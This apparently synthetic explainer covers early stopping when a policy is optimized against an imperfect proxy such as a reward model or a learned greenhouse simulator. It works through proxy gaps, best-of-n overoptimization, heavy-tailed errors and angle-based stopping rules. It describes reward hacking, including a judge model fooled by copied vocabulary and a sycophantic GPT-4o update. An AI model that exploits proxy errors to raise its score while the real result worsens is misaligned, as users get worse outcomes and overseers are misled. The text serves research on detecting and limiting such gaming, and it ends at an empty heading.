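# Early stopping when optimizing against learned models and proxy objectives

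## What is early stopping against an imperfect objective?

Early stopping means ending an iterative optimization before it would otherwise finish, because further steps would make the result worse. Engineers have long used it when fitting models to data. It is harder to do when they optimize against a stand-in for what they want, such as a simulator learned from records or a model that predicts which answers people will prefer. The stand-in is easy to query but wrong in places. Early on, raising the score it gives usually improves the real result too. Later, the score may rise mainly because of the stand-in's errors, and somebody has to decide when to stop, often without seeing the real result.

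Suppose a grower wants a computer to run the heating and vents of a greenhouse. The computer follows a policy, a rule that maps each state (indoor temperature, weather forecast, hour of the day) to an action (a heater setting and a vent position). The true objective is the value of the crop minus the fuel bill, over weeks of real operation. Testing thousands of policies in a real greenhouse would take decades and kill many plants, so an engineer uses two years of records from the old controller to train a learned dynamics model, which predicts the next state and reward after an action. The engineer then trains the policy inside that model. A rollout is one simulated sequence of states and actions, and its return is the sum of the rewards along it. The proxy objective is the average return that the model predicts for a policy. The engineer saves copies of the policy during training, called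 checkpoints, and must choose one to install.

The old controller never kept the vents shut on a hot afternoon, so the records contain no such afternoon. The model may wrongly predict that shut vents save fuel at no cost to the plants. An optimizer that searches long enough is likely to find this error, and the proxy return won't reveal it. Overoptimization is the stretch of training in which the proxy keeps rising while the true objective falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this pattern in language models, using a reward model trained to predict preferences as the proxy.

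### The gap, and where to stop

Every checkpoint has two returns, the one the model predicts and the one the greenhouse would deliver. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, writes them as Ĵ(π) and J(π), where π is the policy, and calls the difference g(π) = Ĵ(π) − J(π) the signed proxy gap. Rearranging gives

J(π) = Ĵ(π) − g(π).

True return is proxy return minus the gap. The sign of the gap is a convention, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses the opposite one. The equation holds by definition, wherever the errors come from. If another block of training raises the proxy by ΔĴ and the gap by Δg, true return changes by ΔĴ − Δg. Further training raises true return as long as the proxy gain exceeds the growth of the gap, and the ideal stopping point is where the two are equal.

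The numbers below are invented, in euros per week.

| Policy updates | Proxy return | Gap | True return | Proxy gain in this block | Gap growth in this block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 90 | – | – |
| 100 | 130 | 14 | 116 | 30 | 4 |
| 200 | 150 | 20 | 130 | 20 | 6 |
| 300 | 164 | 29 | 135 | 14 | 9 |
| 400 | 174 | 41 | 133 | 10 | 12 |
| 500 | 181 | 56 | 125 | 7 | 15 |
| 600 | 186 | 74 | 112 | 5 | 18 |

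Up to 300 updates, each block adds more to the proxy than to the gap, so true return rises. The next block adds 10 to the proxy and 12 to the gap, and true return falls from 135 to 133. The engineer sees only the proxy column, which keeps rising, a little more slowly with each block, and doesn't show that true return starts to fall after 300 updates.

The size of the gap has no bearing on the choice. If the model overrated every checkpoint by a further 50 euros, the best one would still be the one at 300 updates. Wahi gives the limiting case: a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant ranks every output correctly, so selecting harder with it does no systematic harm. At the other extreme a proxy gain can be almost all gap. Wahi cites a production system in which an automatic edit to a prompt raised the share of explanations that a judge model accepted from 23.1% to 80.0%, by copying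 the judge's favourite vocabulary. The system's precision at finding defects, which was its actual job, did not change. (Those two figures measure different things, so subtracting one from the other would mean little. The gap needs a common unit, which euros supply and most reward-model scores do not.)

When the curves are smooth, true return peaks where the proxy and the gap have equal slopes. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) work through a toy case in *Critical-State RL* in which training increases a single number θ, the proxy is 1 − e^(−θ) and the gap is cθ. The proxy's slope is e^(−θ) and the gap's slope is c, so true return peaks at θ = −ln c. For c = 0.15 that is about 1.90, which training reaches near step 10. From step 10 to step 60, the proxy rises from 0.847 to 0.969 while true return falls from 0.565 to 0.449. If the gap grows three times as fast, with c = 0.45, the peak comes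 earlier, at step 2.

Chen and colleagues also simulated a common rule that halts training after four evaluations without improvement, with a little noise added to the evaluations. When the rule monitored the true return, it stopped at step 9.2 on average, with a true return of 0.560. When it monitored the proxy, it stopped at step 19.0, with a true return of 0.547. The loss is surprisingly small, in good part because the proxy in this toy example flattens early, so noise soon hides its remaining gains and triggers the rule. If a proxy kept rising steadily, the rule would not halt training, even if the true return were falling the whole time.

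### Why a validation set does not settle it

In supervised learning the same question has a fairly easy answer. When the engineer fits the dynamics model to the greenhouse records, she can set aside a fifth of them as a validation set and track the model's error on it. The error falls at first, then rises once the model begins to fit quirks of the training records, and she stops training when the rise begins. This works because the validation records come from the same distribution as the cases on which she will judge the model, and because training the model doesn't change those records.

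Policy optimization breaks both conditions. Each update changes the situations the policy brings about, and therefore where the dynamics model has to be accurate. The validation records show how well the model predicts a greenhouse under the old controller, so the model could still score well on them after the policy has learned to keep the vents shut. Wang and colleagues describe the same drift in language models, where strong optimization pushes the policy towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data. Optimization can also fail without drift. Wahi points out that a proxy can be badly wrong about behaviour close to the starting policy, in which case the optimizer only has to produce more of that behaviour.

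Testing on new prompts does not help if the same flawed evaluator scores the responses. In *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, Lambert distinguishes over-optimization from overfitting, where the training and held-out scores measure the same task on different data. In over-optimization, the policy does get better at the proxy, even on held-out prompts, but the proxy is the wrong measure. Lambert concludes that this is a measurement problem, not a generalization problem. That seems slightly too simple for learned proxies, because their errors are often the evaluator's own failures to generalize.

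Chen and colleagues found that two such scores peaked at different steps when they trained a language model to use software tools. The score on validation examples from the training domain, conversations about buying a home, rose from 0.602 to a high of 0.718 at step 35. The score on the outside benchmark peaked earlier, reaching 0.545 at step 15. Each benchmark figure comes from a single evaluation, so the exact step of that peak is uncertain, but a developer who relied on the in-domain score would have picked a different checkpoint from one who used the benchmark.

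OpenAI ran into the problem in April 2025, when it shipped an update to GPT-4o, trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, that made the model validate almost anything a user told it. The company withdrew the update three days later. According to Lambert, the new version had looked good on offline benchmarks and test users had preferred it. Expert testers said it "felt off", but OpenAI had no deployment evaluation that tracked sycophancy.

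### What an engineer can cap

If no score shows when further optimization starts to hurt true performance, the engineer can still limit how far the optimizer goes. The simplest way is to cap the number of update steps, which is how many times training changes the policy. With a learned dynamics model, the engineer can also cap the length of simulated rollouts, because each prediction feeds the next and small errors build up. For this reason, some methods start many short rollouts from recorded states. The other two common limits are on the number of candidates and on divergence from the starting policy.

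Best-of-n, one of the simplest optimizers, draws n candidates from a fixed policy, scores each with the proxy and keeps the one with the highest score. For example, the starting policy might generate ten heating plans for tomorrow, and the greenhouse would run the one that the dynamics model rates highest. No parameters change, and a larger n means stronger optimization against the proxy.

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a new policy π and a starting policy π₀ it is

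KL(π‖π₀) = E[ln(π(y)/π₀(y))], with the average taken over outputs y drawn from π.

The KL divergence of the new policy from the starting policy is the logarithm of how many times likelier an action is under the new policy than under the starting one, averaged over the actions the new policy takes. Natural logarithms give the result in nats. If the starting policy chooses between two actions with equal probability and the new policy always chooses the same one, the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* uses this number as the amount of optimization done.

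To calculate how far best-of-n moves from the original model, researchers long used the formula ln n − (n−1)/n, which gives 1.40 nats for n = 10 and about 10 nats for n = 60,000. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024) that this is an upper bound, not the exact value. In the coin-toss case, best-of-n can never move more than 0.69 nats, however large n is, because the most it can do is choose the same side every time.

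All four caps limit movement, but none directly limits the growth of the gap. A small example from Wahi shows that a smaller movement can leave a larger gap. A starting policy picks among three worthless outputs with equal probability, and the proxy wrongly awards one of them a full point, so the gap is 0.33. Moving the policy 0.280 nats away from the overrated output shrinks the gap to 0.15, while moving it only 0.013 nats towards that output raises the gap to 0.40.

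### The highest score overstates itself

Choosing the checkpoint with the best score tends to overestimate its value, even when the scores are right on average. Suppose that ten checkpoints are each worth 130 euros a week, and that the estimate for each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 8 euros. Because the checkpoints are equally good, the one with the highest estimate is the one with the largest positive error. The expected maximum of ten standard normal errors is about 1.54, according to the table in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, so the highest estimate will be about 142 euros on average, 12 more than the checkpoint is worth. The expected overestimate grows slowly with the number of candidates, from 0.85 standard deviations for three to 2.51 for a hundred.

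Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse, a name introduced in *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006). *Valuing Winners* (2026) derives it from Jensen's inequality. The maximum is a convex function, so the average of the highest estimate is at least as large as the highest of the true averages. The curse weakens as the differences between the options' true values grow. In a corrected simulation of three options, Smith and Winkler (2007) found an expected disappointment of 0.85 when the true values were equal, 0.54 at a separation of 1 and 0.07 at a separation of 3. Neighbouring checkpoints late in a training run tend to be nearly equal, so they fall at the high-disappointment end of that range.

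The choice itself may be sensible, and the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) stresses that the error is in the naive estimate of its value. The estimate still matters for deciding when to stop, because an engineer who compares the best score so far with the old controller's score will conclude that the controller has improved when it has not.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured how large this bias can get. They had language models rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite whenever it scored better on a small set of test questions. With 16 questions, the final score exceeded accuracy on held-out questions by 13 to 20 points; with 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points. The questions had correct answers, so the score was a fair but noisy measure of the true objective. A proxy with systematic errors would add those errors to the gap. Harmful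 proposals make the bias worse, because a harmful change is accepted only when noise raises its score. In these experiments, only 4 to 39% of rewrites after the first round were improvements.

### Three information situations

How well an engineer can choose a stopping point depends on what she can measure besides the proxy. In the worst case, she has no measurements of the true objective. For example, the greenhouse may still be under construction, and the dynamics model may have come from a supplier who kept the records. She can compute how far the policy has moved, or check whether several separately trained models agree about it, but neither measures true return. Her stopping rule therefore has to rest on an assumption about how fast the gap between predicted and true return can grow.

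If she has only the old controller's records and cannot yet run anything new, she can try off-policy evaluation, which uses data from other policies to estimate how well a policy would perform. This works where the old controller at least sometimes took the actions that the new policy prefers. The records include no hot afternoon with the vents shut, so she has no data to reweight or compare for that habit. The estimate becomes less reliable as the new policy moves away from the old controller, which is also when she most needs it.

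Deciding when to stop is easiest when the engineer can test a few checkpoints in the real greenhouse, running each for a week at some risk to the crop to see what it earns. The simplest rule for using a series of such tests appears in *EvalStop* (2026), a system for platforms that train many language models at once. It ends a run after k consecutive declines in the evaluation score and keeps the best checkpoint. Applied to the true returns in the table with k = 2, the rule would stop at 500 updates and go back to the checkpoint from 300, after six weeks of testing in the real greenhouse.

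However, weather varies from week to week, and a fall from 135 to 133 would be too small to detect amid that noise. Hu and Tang found that scoring the starting and current instructions on 64 fresh questions removed the average bias from the reported gain, but single estimates were still off by about 6 points. If the engineer uses a check to pick a checkpoint, the check's result is no longer a fair estimate of that checkpoint's performance, because it is the highest of several noisy scores. To learn what the installed policy earns, the engineer has to run it for one more week that isn't used to make the choice.

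## When does further optimization start to do harm?

Stopping rules are meant for cases where the true objective rises to a peak and then falls. With some imperfect proxies, however, more optimization always helps, with others it does harm from the first step, and a few produce more than one peak. It is easiest to see which proxy errors cause which curve in best-of-n, because only the number of candidates changes.

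### Noise that never reverses the gain

Suppose that each candidate's proxy score is its true value X plus an error Z, that both follow normal distributions, and that the error has nothing to do with the true value. The expected true value of a candidate with score s is then a straight line in s:

E[X | X + Z = s] = E[X] + (s − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X)/(Var(X) + Var(Z)).

The slope is the regression coefficient, which is the covariance of X with X + Z divided by the variance of X + Z. Because X and Z are independent, the covariance equals Var(X). Best-of-n selects only on the score, so the selected sample's expected true value follows the same line.

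Suppose the true values of the greenhouse's candidate heating plans have a standard deviation of 6 euros and the model's errors have one of 8. The scores then have a standard deviation of 10, and the slope of expected true value against score is 36/100, or 0.36. The best-scoring of ten plans scores about 15.4 euros above the average plan and is worth about 5.5 euros more. The best-scoring of a hundred scores about 25.1 euros above the average and is worth about 9.0 more. The gap between score and true value widens from 9.9 to 16.1 euros, but each extra euro of score still adds about 36 cents of true value, so the engineer has no reason to stop apart from the resources that sampling uses.

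Gao and colleagues derived this line, but their gold scores rose and then fell, so they concluded that independent normal noise could not be the whole explanation. They attributed most of the fall to outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model would keep giving longer answers higher scores well past the point where extra length helps.

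### Errors with heavy tails

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Financial returns are a familiar example, while the normal distribution is light-tailed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models strong optimization as a random choice among outputs whose score exceeds a threshold. It proves that if the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected true value of the chosen output returns to the starting policy's average as the threshold rises. A very high score requires either an extraordinary true value or an extraordinary error, and the error is by far the more common cause, so the chosen output is an ordinary one with a huge error. If the error's tail is instead lighter than any exponential and the true value has no upper limit, expected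 true value grows without bound as the threshold rises.

If the proxy's errors are independent of the true values, heavy tails can erase the whole early gain but can't push the average true score below its starting level. A better output always has a better chance of getting the top proxy score, so the best-of-n winner is, on average, at least as good as a random draw. If the average true score does fall below its starting level, the errors must be related to the true values.

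A limit on KL divergence also gives less protection when errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose each output of the starting policy has a 1/s³ chance of scoring above s on the proxy. A new policy copies the starting policy, except that 1% of its outputs score above 1,000. This raises the average score by about 15 points, with a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats. If instead only one output in 10,000 is changed to score above 100,000, the gain is still about 15 points, but the KL divergence is only about 0.0024 nats. Kwa and colleagues proved that some such policy exists for any target score and any cap on KL divergence, however small. If true value is light-tailed, a tight cap keeps its average close to where it began, because almost all outputs are the same as before, but the proxy gain made within the cap may be entirely error.

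An optimizer might not find such a policy, and Kwa and colleagues doubted that the reward models of the time allowed one. They scored 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model with an open reward model, Starling 7B-alpha, and the scores looked roughly normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best sequence 1% of the time would diverge by 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03, far less than ordinary selection could gain for the same divergence.

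### Errors that depend on the true value

If reward-model errors are light-tailed, the theorem for independent errors predicts steady improvement, yet experiments show true scores falling. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent. In their example, true value follows a standard normal distribution. The proxy equals the true value except when the true value is between −1 and 1, where the proxy adds a normal error with mean zero and a standard deviation of 2. This proxy looks harmless because its error has a light tail and averages zero at every true value.

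Working the example through shows a clear fall. Outputs that score at least 1 have an average true value of about 0.74. For outputs that score at least 4, the average is about 0.32, because nearly all of them are mediocre outputs with a large positive error. (At still higher thresholds the average creeps up towards 1. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but the selection increasingly favours outputs at the top of the noisy range.)

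Such drops are easy to produce with real reward models. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) drew up to 512 answers per question from a small Llama model and selected among them with a reward model. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 answers. On the harder BigBench-Hard questions, it fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7%. When Yu and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the score of any answer unlike the model's typical responses, the drop shrank, with GSM8K accuracy peaking at 82.6% and ending at 81.1%. The exact stopping point matters much less when the engineer can repair the proxy like this.

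### One peak, or several?

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) examines whether true reward can rise again after it falls. It replaces each proxy score with its rank u, from 0 for the lowest-scoring output to 1 for the highest. A random output's rank is uniformly distributed, while the rank of the best-of-n winner has density n·u^(n−1), which concentrates near 1 as n grows. If r(u) is the average true reward of outputs at rank u, then the expected true reward under best-of-n is the average of r(u) weighted by that density.

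Their theorem says that expected true reward either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once, at a peak or a trough. It assumes that:

- a stronger setting of the optimizer shifts probability towards higher ranks, so that the ratio of the new density to the old one always rises with rank;
- the rate at which the logarithm of the density changes with the setting is continuous and also rises with rank;
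- true reward is bounded.

Best-of-n satisfies the first two. So does best-of-Poisson, a variant that Khalaf and colleagues introduced, which draws the number of candidates at random.

The theorem is too broad as stated, though. Suppose true reward is 1 for ranks between 0.5 and 0.9 and for ranks above 0.99, and 0 elsewhere. Expected true reward is then 0.9ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ + 1 − 0.99ⁿ. It rises to 0.63 at n = 3, falls to 0.29 at n = 25 and then climbs towards 1. Stopping at the first peak would miss the better results at n = 500. The proof relies on a classical result about how often an average can change sign, but that result applies only when the function being averaged is fixed, and here it changes with n.

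The conclusion does hold if r(u) has a single peak. Under that condition, *Whether or Where?* (2026) proves that once one more sample stops helping in best-of-n, no later sample helps either. It also warns against averaging over different kinds of prompt. If easy prompts peak early and hard prompts late, the averaged curve can have several turning points even though each group's curve has only one. Separate curves for each group avoid the problem.

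### The hacking threshold and HedgeTune

Khalaf and colleagues call the setting after which true reward falls, while the proxy and the KL divergence keep rising, the hacking threshold. For best-of-n it is the n at which the derivative of expected true reward is zero:

∫₀¹ r(u)(1 + n ln u)u^(n−1) du = 0.

In a hypothetical example, an output's true reward is r(u) = u − u¹⁰⁰, where u is its rank under the proxy, scaled from 0 to 1. True reward rises with rank until about the 95th percentile, then falls to zero at the top. If we draw n outputs and keep the one the proxy ranks highest, the expected true reward is n/(n+1) − n/(n+100). This is 0.49 for a single draw, peaks at 0.82 when n = 10, and returns to 0.49 by n = 100. Although the proxy correctly orders the bottom 95% of outputs, choosing its favorite of a hundred is no better on average than choosing at random.

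Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune algorithm estimates the threshold from a one-time sample of outputs that have both a proxy score and a true score. It converts the proxy scores to ranks and solves the equation numerically, without access to the policy. It can also tune soft best-of-n, which picks a candidate with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). The choice is nearly uniform when λ is small and approaches ordinary best-of-n as λ grows. In this case, HedgeTune keeps n fixed and solves for the λ at which proxy score and true reward are uncorrelated among the selected outputs.

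In a synthetic test, Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 responses to one prompt and made the true score fall as the proxy score rose, but only among the highest-scoring responses. When this affected the top 5%, a well-chosen λ gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from around n = 50. They then trained small reward models as proxies on preferences from a larger model, which provided the gold score. Some proxies were trained on clean labels and others on data with 25% of the labels wrong. The proxies scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Where the gold score rose and then fell, tuning λ found the peak. Where a proxy conflicted with the gold score throughout, the best λ was zero, which leaves the starting policy unchanged.

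Those experiments had far more true scores than most engineers can collect. The threshold depends on r(u) at the highest percentiles, where a random sample contains few outputs. Among 1,000 outputs, only about ten lie above the 99th percentile. To learn where the true score starts to fall, the greenhouse engineer would have to try plans she suspects are bad.

### Right answers against wrong ones

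For problems with checkable answers, *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) explains the shape of the curve by the score distributions of right and wrong answers. Best-of-n succeeds when the highest-scoring right answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. If both distributions are normal, sampling two candidates instead of one improves accuracy when right answers have the higher mean score. With very many candidates, accuracy depends mainly on which distribution has the larger standard deviation, because the highest of n normal scores grows roughly as μ + σ√(2 ln n), where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation.

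| Higher mean score | Larger spread | Accuracy as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | Right answers | Rises towards 1 |
| Right answers | Wrong answers | Rises, then falls towards 0 |
| Wrong answers | Right answers | Falls, then rises towards 1 |
| Wrong answers | Wrong answers | Falls towards 0 |

None of this requires heavy tails. Accuracy can fall below that of a random draw because the errors depend on whether an answer is right, as in the example from Kwa and colleagues.

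In the rise-and-fall case, setting the two maxima equal gives the point where wrong answers catch up:

n* = exp[(μ_right − μ_wrong)² / (2(σ_wrong − σ_right)²)].

This is the n at which the two maxima cross. It only approximates the best n, although the two agreed well in simulations with normally distributed scores. It is also very sensitive to the difference between the mean scores of right and wrong answers. For one reward model on GSM8K, the mean scores were 4.2 for right answers and 1.1 for wrong ones, with variances of 1.9 and 5.3, which gives n* ≈ 280. If the difference between the means were 10% larger, n* would be about 910.

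Yano and colleagues turned the formula into a stopping test that needs no labels. As scores for a question come in, the test fits a mixture of two normal distributions to them and treats the one with the higher mean as the scores of correct answers. Once at least 32 candidates have been drawn, it stops sampling if the other distribution has the larger spread and the estimated n* is no greater than the number drawn so far.

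The experiment covered 2,878 problem-model pairs, with 10,000 responses for each. The test helped most on problems where accuracy fell as more candidates were sampled. With a reward model from the Allen Institute for AI, accuracy on those problems was 19.0% at n = 32. By n = 8,192 it had dropped to 5.7% without the test and 11.6% with it, so the test recovered a little less than half of the loss. Over all problems, the test raised accuracy from 34.3% to 35.0% and reduced sampling by 32%. With a Skywork reward model, it reduced sampling by 28% and left overall accuracy almost unchanged (39.5% without the test, 39.4% with it). Stopping at 32 candidates on every problem would have protected accuracy on the problems where it declines, but overall accuracy with the Allen Institute model would have been only 31.5%.

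The test stops too soon when wrong answers have the higher mean and the smaller spread. It then treats the wrong answers as the right ones and ends sampling before accuracy can recover. This pattern occurred in only 1.4% of cases, while 70.8% had the means and spreads that eventually lead to a fall in accuracy. Requiring the means to differ by at least one point cuts those shares to 0.4% and 57.2%. The test never triggers when wrong answers have both the higher mean and the larger spread, as in roughly 10% of cases, so sampling continues even though accuracy falls from the start.

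The 70.8% includes problems that had not yet peaked. Overall accuracy was still rising at n = 8,192 with each of the four reward models in the detailed results, so for many problems the predicted fall must lie beyond any budget that a developer would use.

### Choosing a robot's next movement

Robot experiments are closer to the greenhouse case, because the proxy is a simulator with faulty physics. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking ...* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used π0.5, a policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. At each decision, the policy proposed up to 75 short action sequences. A simulator predicted the next five control steps for each and scored them for safety and progress, and the arm carried out the sequence with the highest score. The arm was also simulated, so its physics could be left intact while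 errors were added only to the scoring simulator. One version added noise of about 10 centimetres to the predicted positions of objects. In two others, the arm in the scoring simulator responded too weakly or too strongly to commands.

They ran 60 task cases ten times each and counted how often the robot finished without breaking a safety constraint. With a single candidate, the robot did so in 43.8% of runs. Using 75 candidates raised this to 49.8% with accurate scoring and 47.0% for the three faulty simulators together. Constraint violations fell from 10.3% to 4.5% with accurate scoring, but only to 9.1% with the faulty simulators. Across the whole benchmark, a flawed simulator lost about half of the gain in safe completion and most of the reduction in violations, but searching with it was no worse than not searching.

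Safe completion did fall in some groups of tasks. On the hardest tasks near simulated people, with an arm model that over-responded, it dropped from 82% at n = 30 to 70% at n = 75. With 18 repetitions instead of ten, it dropped from 77% to 64%. The predicted reward also fell in this group, so it isn't a clear case of the proxy rising while the real result gets worse. The easiest obstacle-avoidance tasks with noisy object positions are a clearer case. Between n = 30 and n = 75, the predicted reward rose from 0.182 to 0.202, while the accurate score of the same actions fell from 0.0229 to 0.0217 and safe completion fell from 16 to 10 episodes out of 50. Khattar and colleagues chose these groups after seeing the results, which makes the falls look more typical than they are.

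Filtering out actions that the faulty simulator predicts to be unsafe is not enough, because a larger search finds more actions whose danger the simulator misses. The researchers applied this filter to the candidates at saved decisions from the runs with noisy positions. The best remaining candidate still broke a constraint at 95 decisions when they considered five candidates, and at 161 when they considered 75. Part of that rise may come from 268 decisions that the smaller count leaves out because none of the first five candidates looked safe.

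Softening the choice among candidates helped more than filtering could. With 75 candidates and the over-responsive arm model, soft best-of-n raised safe completion from 47.8% to 52.2% and cut violations from 9.5% to 7.2%. The improvement was similar with the under-responsive model, though at a different setting, and much smaller with noisy positions. No single setting was best for every kind of error, so an engineer would still need some true outcomes to choose one.

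## Can a stopping point be computed from a bound on the objective's error?

Without any true scores, an engineer can't locate the peak, but she may be able to bound the proxy's error. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) turns such a bound into a stopping rule for policies that act over many steps. (Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.) If the bound is correct, training stops before any step that could lower true return. The bound is expressed as an angle, and the argument for the rule is mostly geometric.

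### Policies as points, rewards as directions

The occupancy measure of a policy is a list of numbers, one for each pair of a state and an action, that records how often the policy visits the state and takes the action there. In symbols,

η(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ · P(state s and action a at step t),

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. With γ = 0.9 the numbers add up to 10. If a greenhouse policy spends a fifth of its discounted time on hot afternoons with the vents open, that entry is 2.

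A policy's return is the sum of each entry times the reward for that pair, J(π) = Σ η(s, a)·R(s, a), so return is a linear function of occupancy. With finitely many states and actions, the occupancies that policies can achieve fill a polytope, a solid with flat faces, and each corner corresponds to a policy that never randomizes. The polytope has |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. With two states and two actions, it is a polygon.

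A reward function also has one number per pair, so it defines a direction in the same space. Part of that direction may point out of the flat space containing the polytope, where no policy can go. Karwowski and colleagues discard that part, call the rest MR, and measure how far apart two rewards are by the angle between their MR vectors. The two rewards rank all policies identically at 0 degrees and in opposite order at 180 degrees.

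### Why true return rises and then falls

Suppose the optimizer always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. Inside the polytope, it moves straight along the proxy's direction, and true return also rises as long as the angle between the two rewards is below 90 degrees. When it reaches a face, it has to turn and move along the face. The new direction still raises the proxy but may lower true return.

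An invented example shows the bend. The greenhouse has only hot afternoons and cold nights, which alternate regardless of what the controller does. According to the model, opening the vents gains 2 euros per afternoon and switching off the heating gains 1 euro per night. The model's figure for the vents is correct, but switching off the heating actually loses 0.5 euros per night because the cold slows the plants. The policies form a square, with the probability of opening the vents along one side and the probability of switching off the heating along the other. The proxy points along (2, 1) and the true reward along (2, −0.5), so the angle between them is 40.6 degrees.

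Training starts at the centre of the square, with both probabilities at 50%. The vent probability rises twice as fast as the heating-off probability, so it reaches 100% when the other reaches 75%. By then true return has risen by 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.875 euros a day. The optimizer then moves along the edge, raising the heating-off probability to 100%, which adds another 0.25 euros a day to the proxy but lowers true return by 0.125.

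The heating error was present from the start, but the gain from the vents outweighed its effect until that gain ran out. In larger problems the path meets many faces, and each turn takes it further from the proxy's own direction, so the risk of a fall in the true objective grows as training goes on.

### The stopping rule

Suppose a training step leads from policy A to policy B. Karwowski and colleagues' Theorem 1 says that some reward within an angle θ of the proxy R₁ ranks A above B exactly when

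[J₁(B) − J₁(A)] / ‖η_B − η_A‖ < sin(θ) · ‖MR₁‖.

The left side is the proxy gain per unit of change in occupancy. On the right, ‖MR₁‖ is the length of the projected proxy reward, which is also the largest gain per unit that any step could achieve. The rule stops optimization at the first step where the inequality holds and keeps policy A.

A step at an angle φ to the proxy achieves cos(φ) times the maximum gain, so the inequality is equivalent to φ + θ > 90°. The true reward may lie θ degrees from the proxy on the side away from the step, which puts it φ + θ degrees from the step. If that angle exceeds 90 degrees, the step could lower true return. If the engineer is sure that the true reward lies within 30 degrees of the proxy, she can continue until the path has turned 60 degrees away from the proxy.

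| Limit on the error, θ | Largest safe turn, φ | Stop when proxy gain per unit falls below this share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 80° | 17% |
| 30° | 60° | 50% |
| 45° | 45° | 71% |
| 60° | 30° | 87% |
| 80° | 10° | 98% |

In the greenhouse example, the edge of the square lies 63.4 degrees from the proxy. With the correct θ of 40.6 degrees, the sum is 104 degrees, so the engineer stops at the turn, where true return peaks. If she had assumed 20 degrees, the sum would have been 83.4, and she would have continued and lost the 0.125 euros. Setting the limit too high can also lose money. If switching off the heating were really worth 0.5 euros a night, the true angle would be only 12.5 degrees, but an engineer who allowed for 40.6 would still stop at the turn and give up 0.125 euros a day.

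The inequality above is the correct one to implement. The paper's pseudocode reverses it, and a program that copied the pseudocode would stop immediately, because the first step runs straight along the proxy. The theorem also requires θ to be at most 90 degrees, although the paper allows up to 180.

A corollary states that the rule also picks the policy with the best worst-case return on the whole path, provided the proxy gain per unit never rises from one step to the next. This is too strong, because the rule can reject a move that improves the worst case. For example, with θ = 30° and rewards of length 1, a move of length 10 at 50° to the proxy could be followed by a move of length 1 at 65° that undoes some of the first move's sideways drift. The rule rejects the second move, even though it would raise the worst-case gain over the starting policy from 1.7 to 2.6. The guarantee that no accepted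 step lowers true return still holds, however the gain per unit changes.

Stopping can only select a policy that training happens to pass through. Karwowski and colleagues' Proposition 4 drops that restriction and maximizes worst-case return over all policies, by maximizing

J₁(π) − tan(θ) · ‖MR₁‖ · ‖η⊥‖,

where η⊥ is the part of the policy's occupancy at right angles to the proxy. Occupancy in the proxy's own direction earns return, and occupancy in any other direction incurs a charge. The charge per unit, relative to the return, is 0.58 at θ = 30° and 1.73 at θ = 60°. This objective has no false peaks, so the optimizer can run until it finishes. In the greenhouse example it selects the same policy as the stopping rule. The paper's experiments tested only the stopping rule.

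### What the caution costs

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on small simulated problems in which they could compute the angle between the two rewards. The problems included grids for an agent to cross, trees of choices, and environments with random transitions between as many as 512 states. For each problem they drew two random reward functions, treated one as true, and made ten proxies by blending in more and more of the other. They then optimized each proxy with increasing strength.

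This produced 30,400 data points, and true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of them. That share is weak evidence of how often real proxies fail, because nobody designs a proxy by blending in a random reward. In a separate set of random problems, proxies at a wider angle from the true reward tended to produce larger falls (a correlation of 0.29) and earlier peaks.

True return never fell with the stopping rule, though numerical errors spoiled 320 of the points. But stopping early usually meant losing some true return, often a lot.

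| Type of problem | Mean loss of true return | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff to avoid | 44% | 44% |
| Grid with one cost-free path | 41% | 36% |
| Grid with random rewards at every cell | 29% | 21% |
| Tree of choices | 20% | 10% |
| Random transitions | 10% | 0.1% |

These figures are for one of two ways of varying the optimizer's strength, and the other gave nearly the same results. In the cliff problems, a quarter of the runs lost more than 70%. With random transitions, the typical run lost almost nothing, but a minority of bad cases raised the average loss to 10%.

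Most of the loss is expected, because four in five runs would not have fallen anyway. But even among the runs that did fall, stopping early often did worse than optimizing to the end.

On a line fitted to the runs in which the return fell, the loss from stopping is 39% when the fall was slight and reaches zero only when the fall was about 21% of the range between the worst and best possible returns. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend the rule when avoiding a fall is essential.

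### Does it stop too early to be useful?

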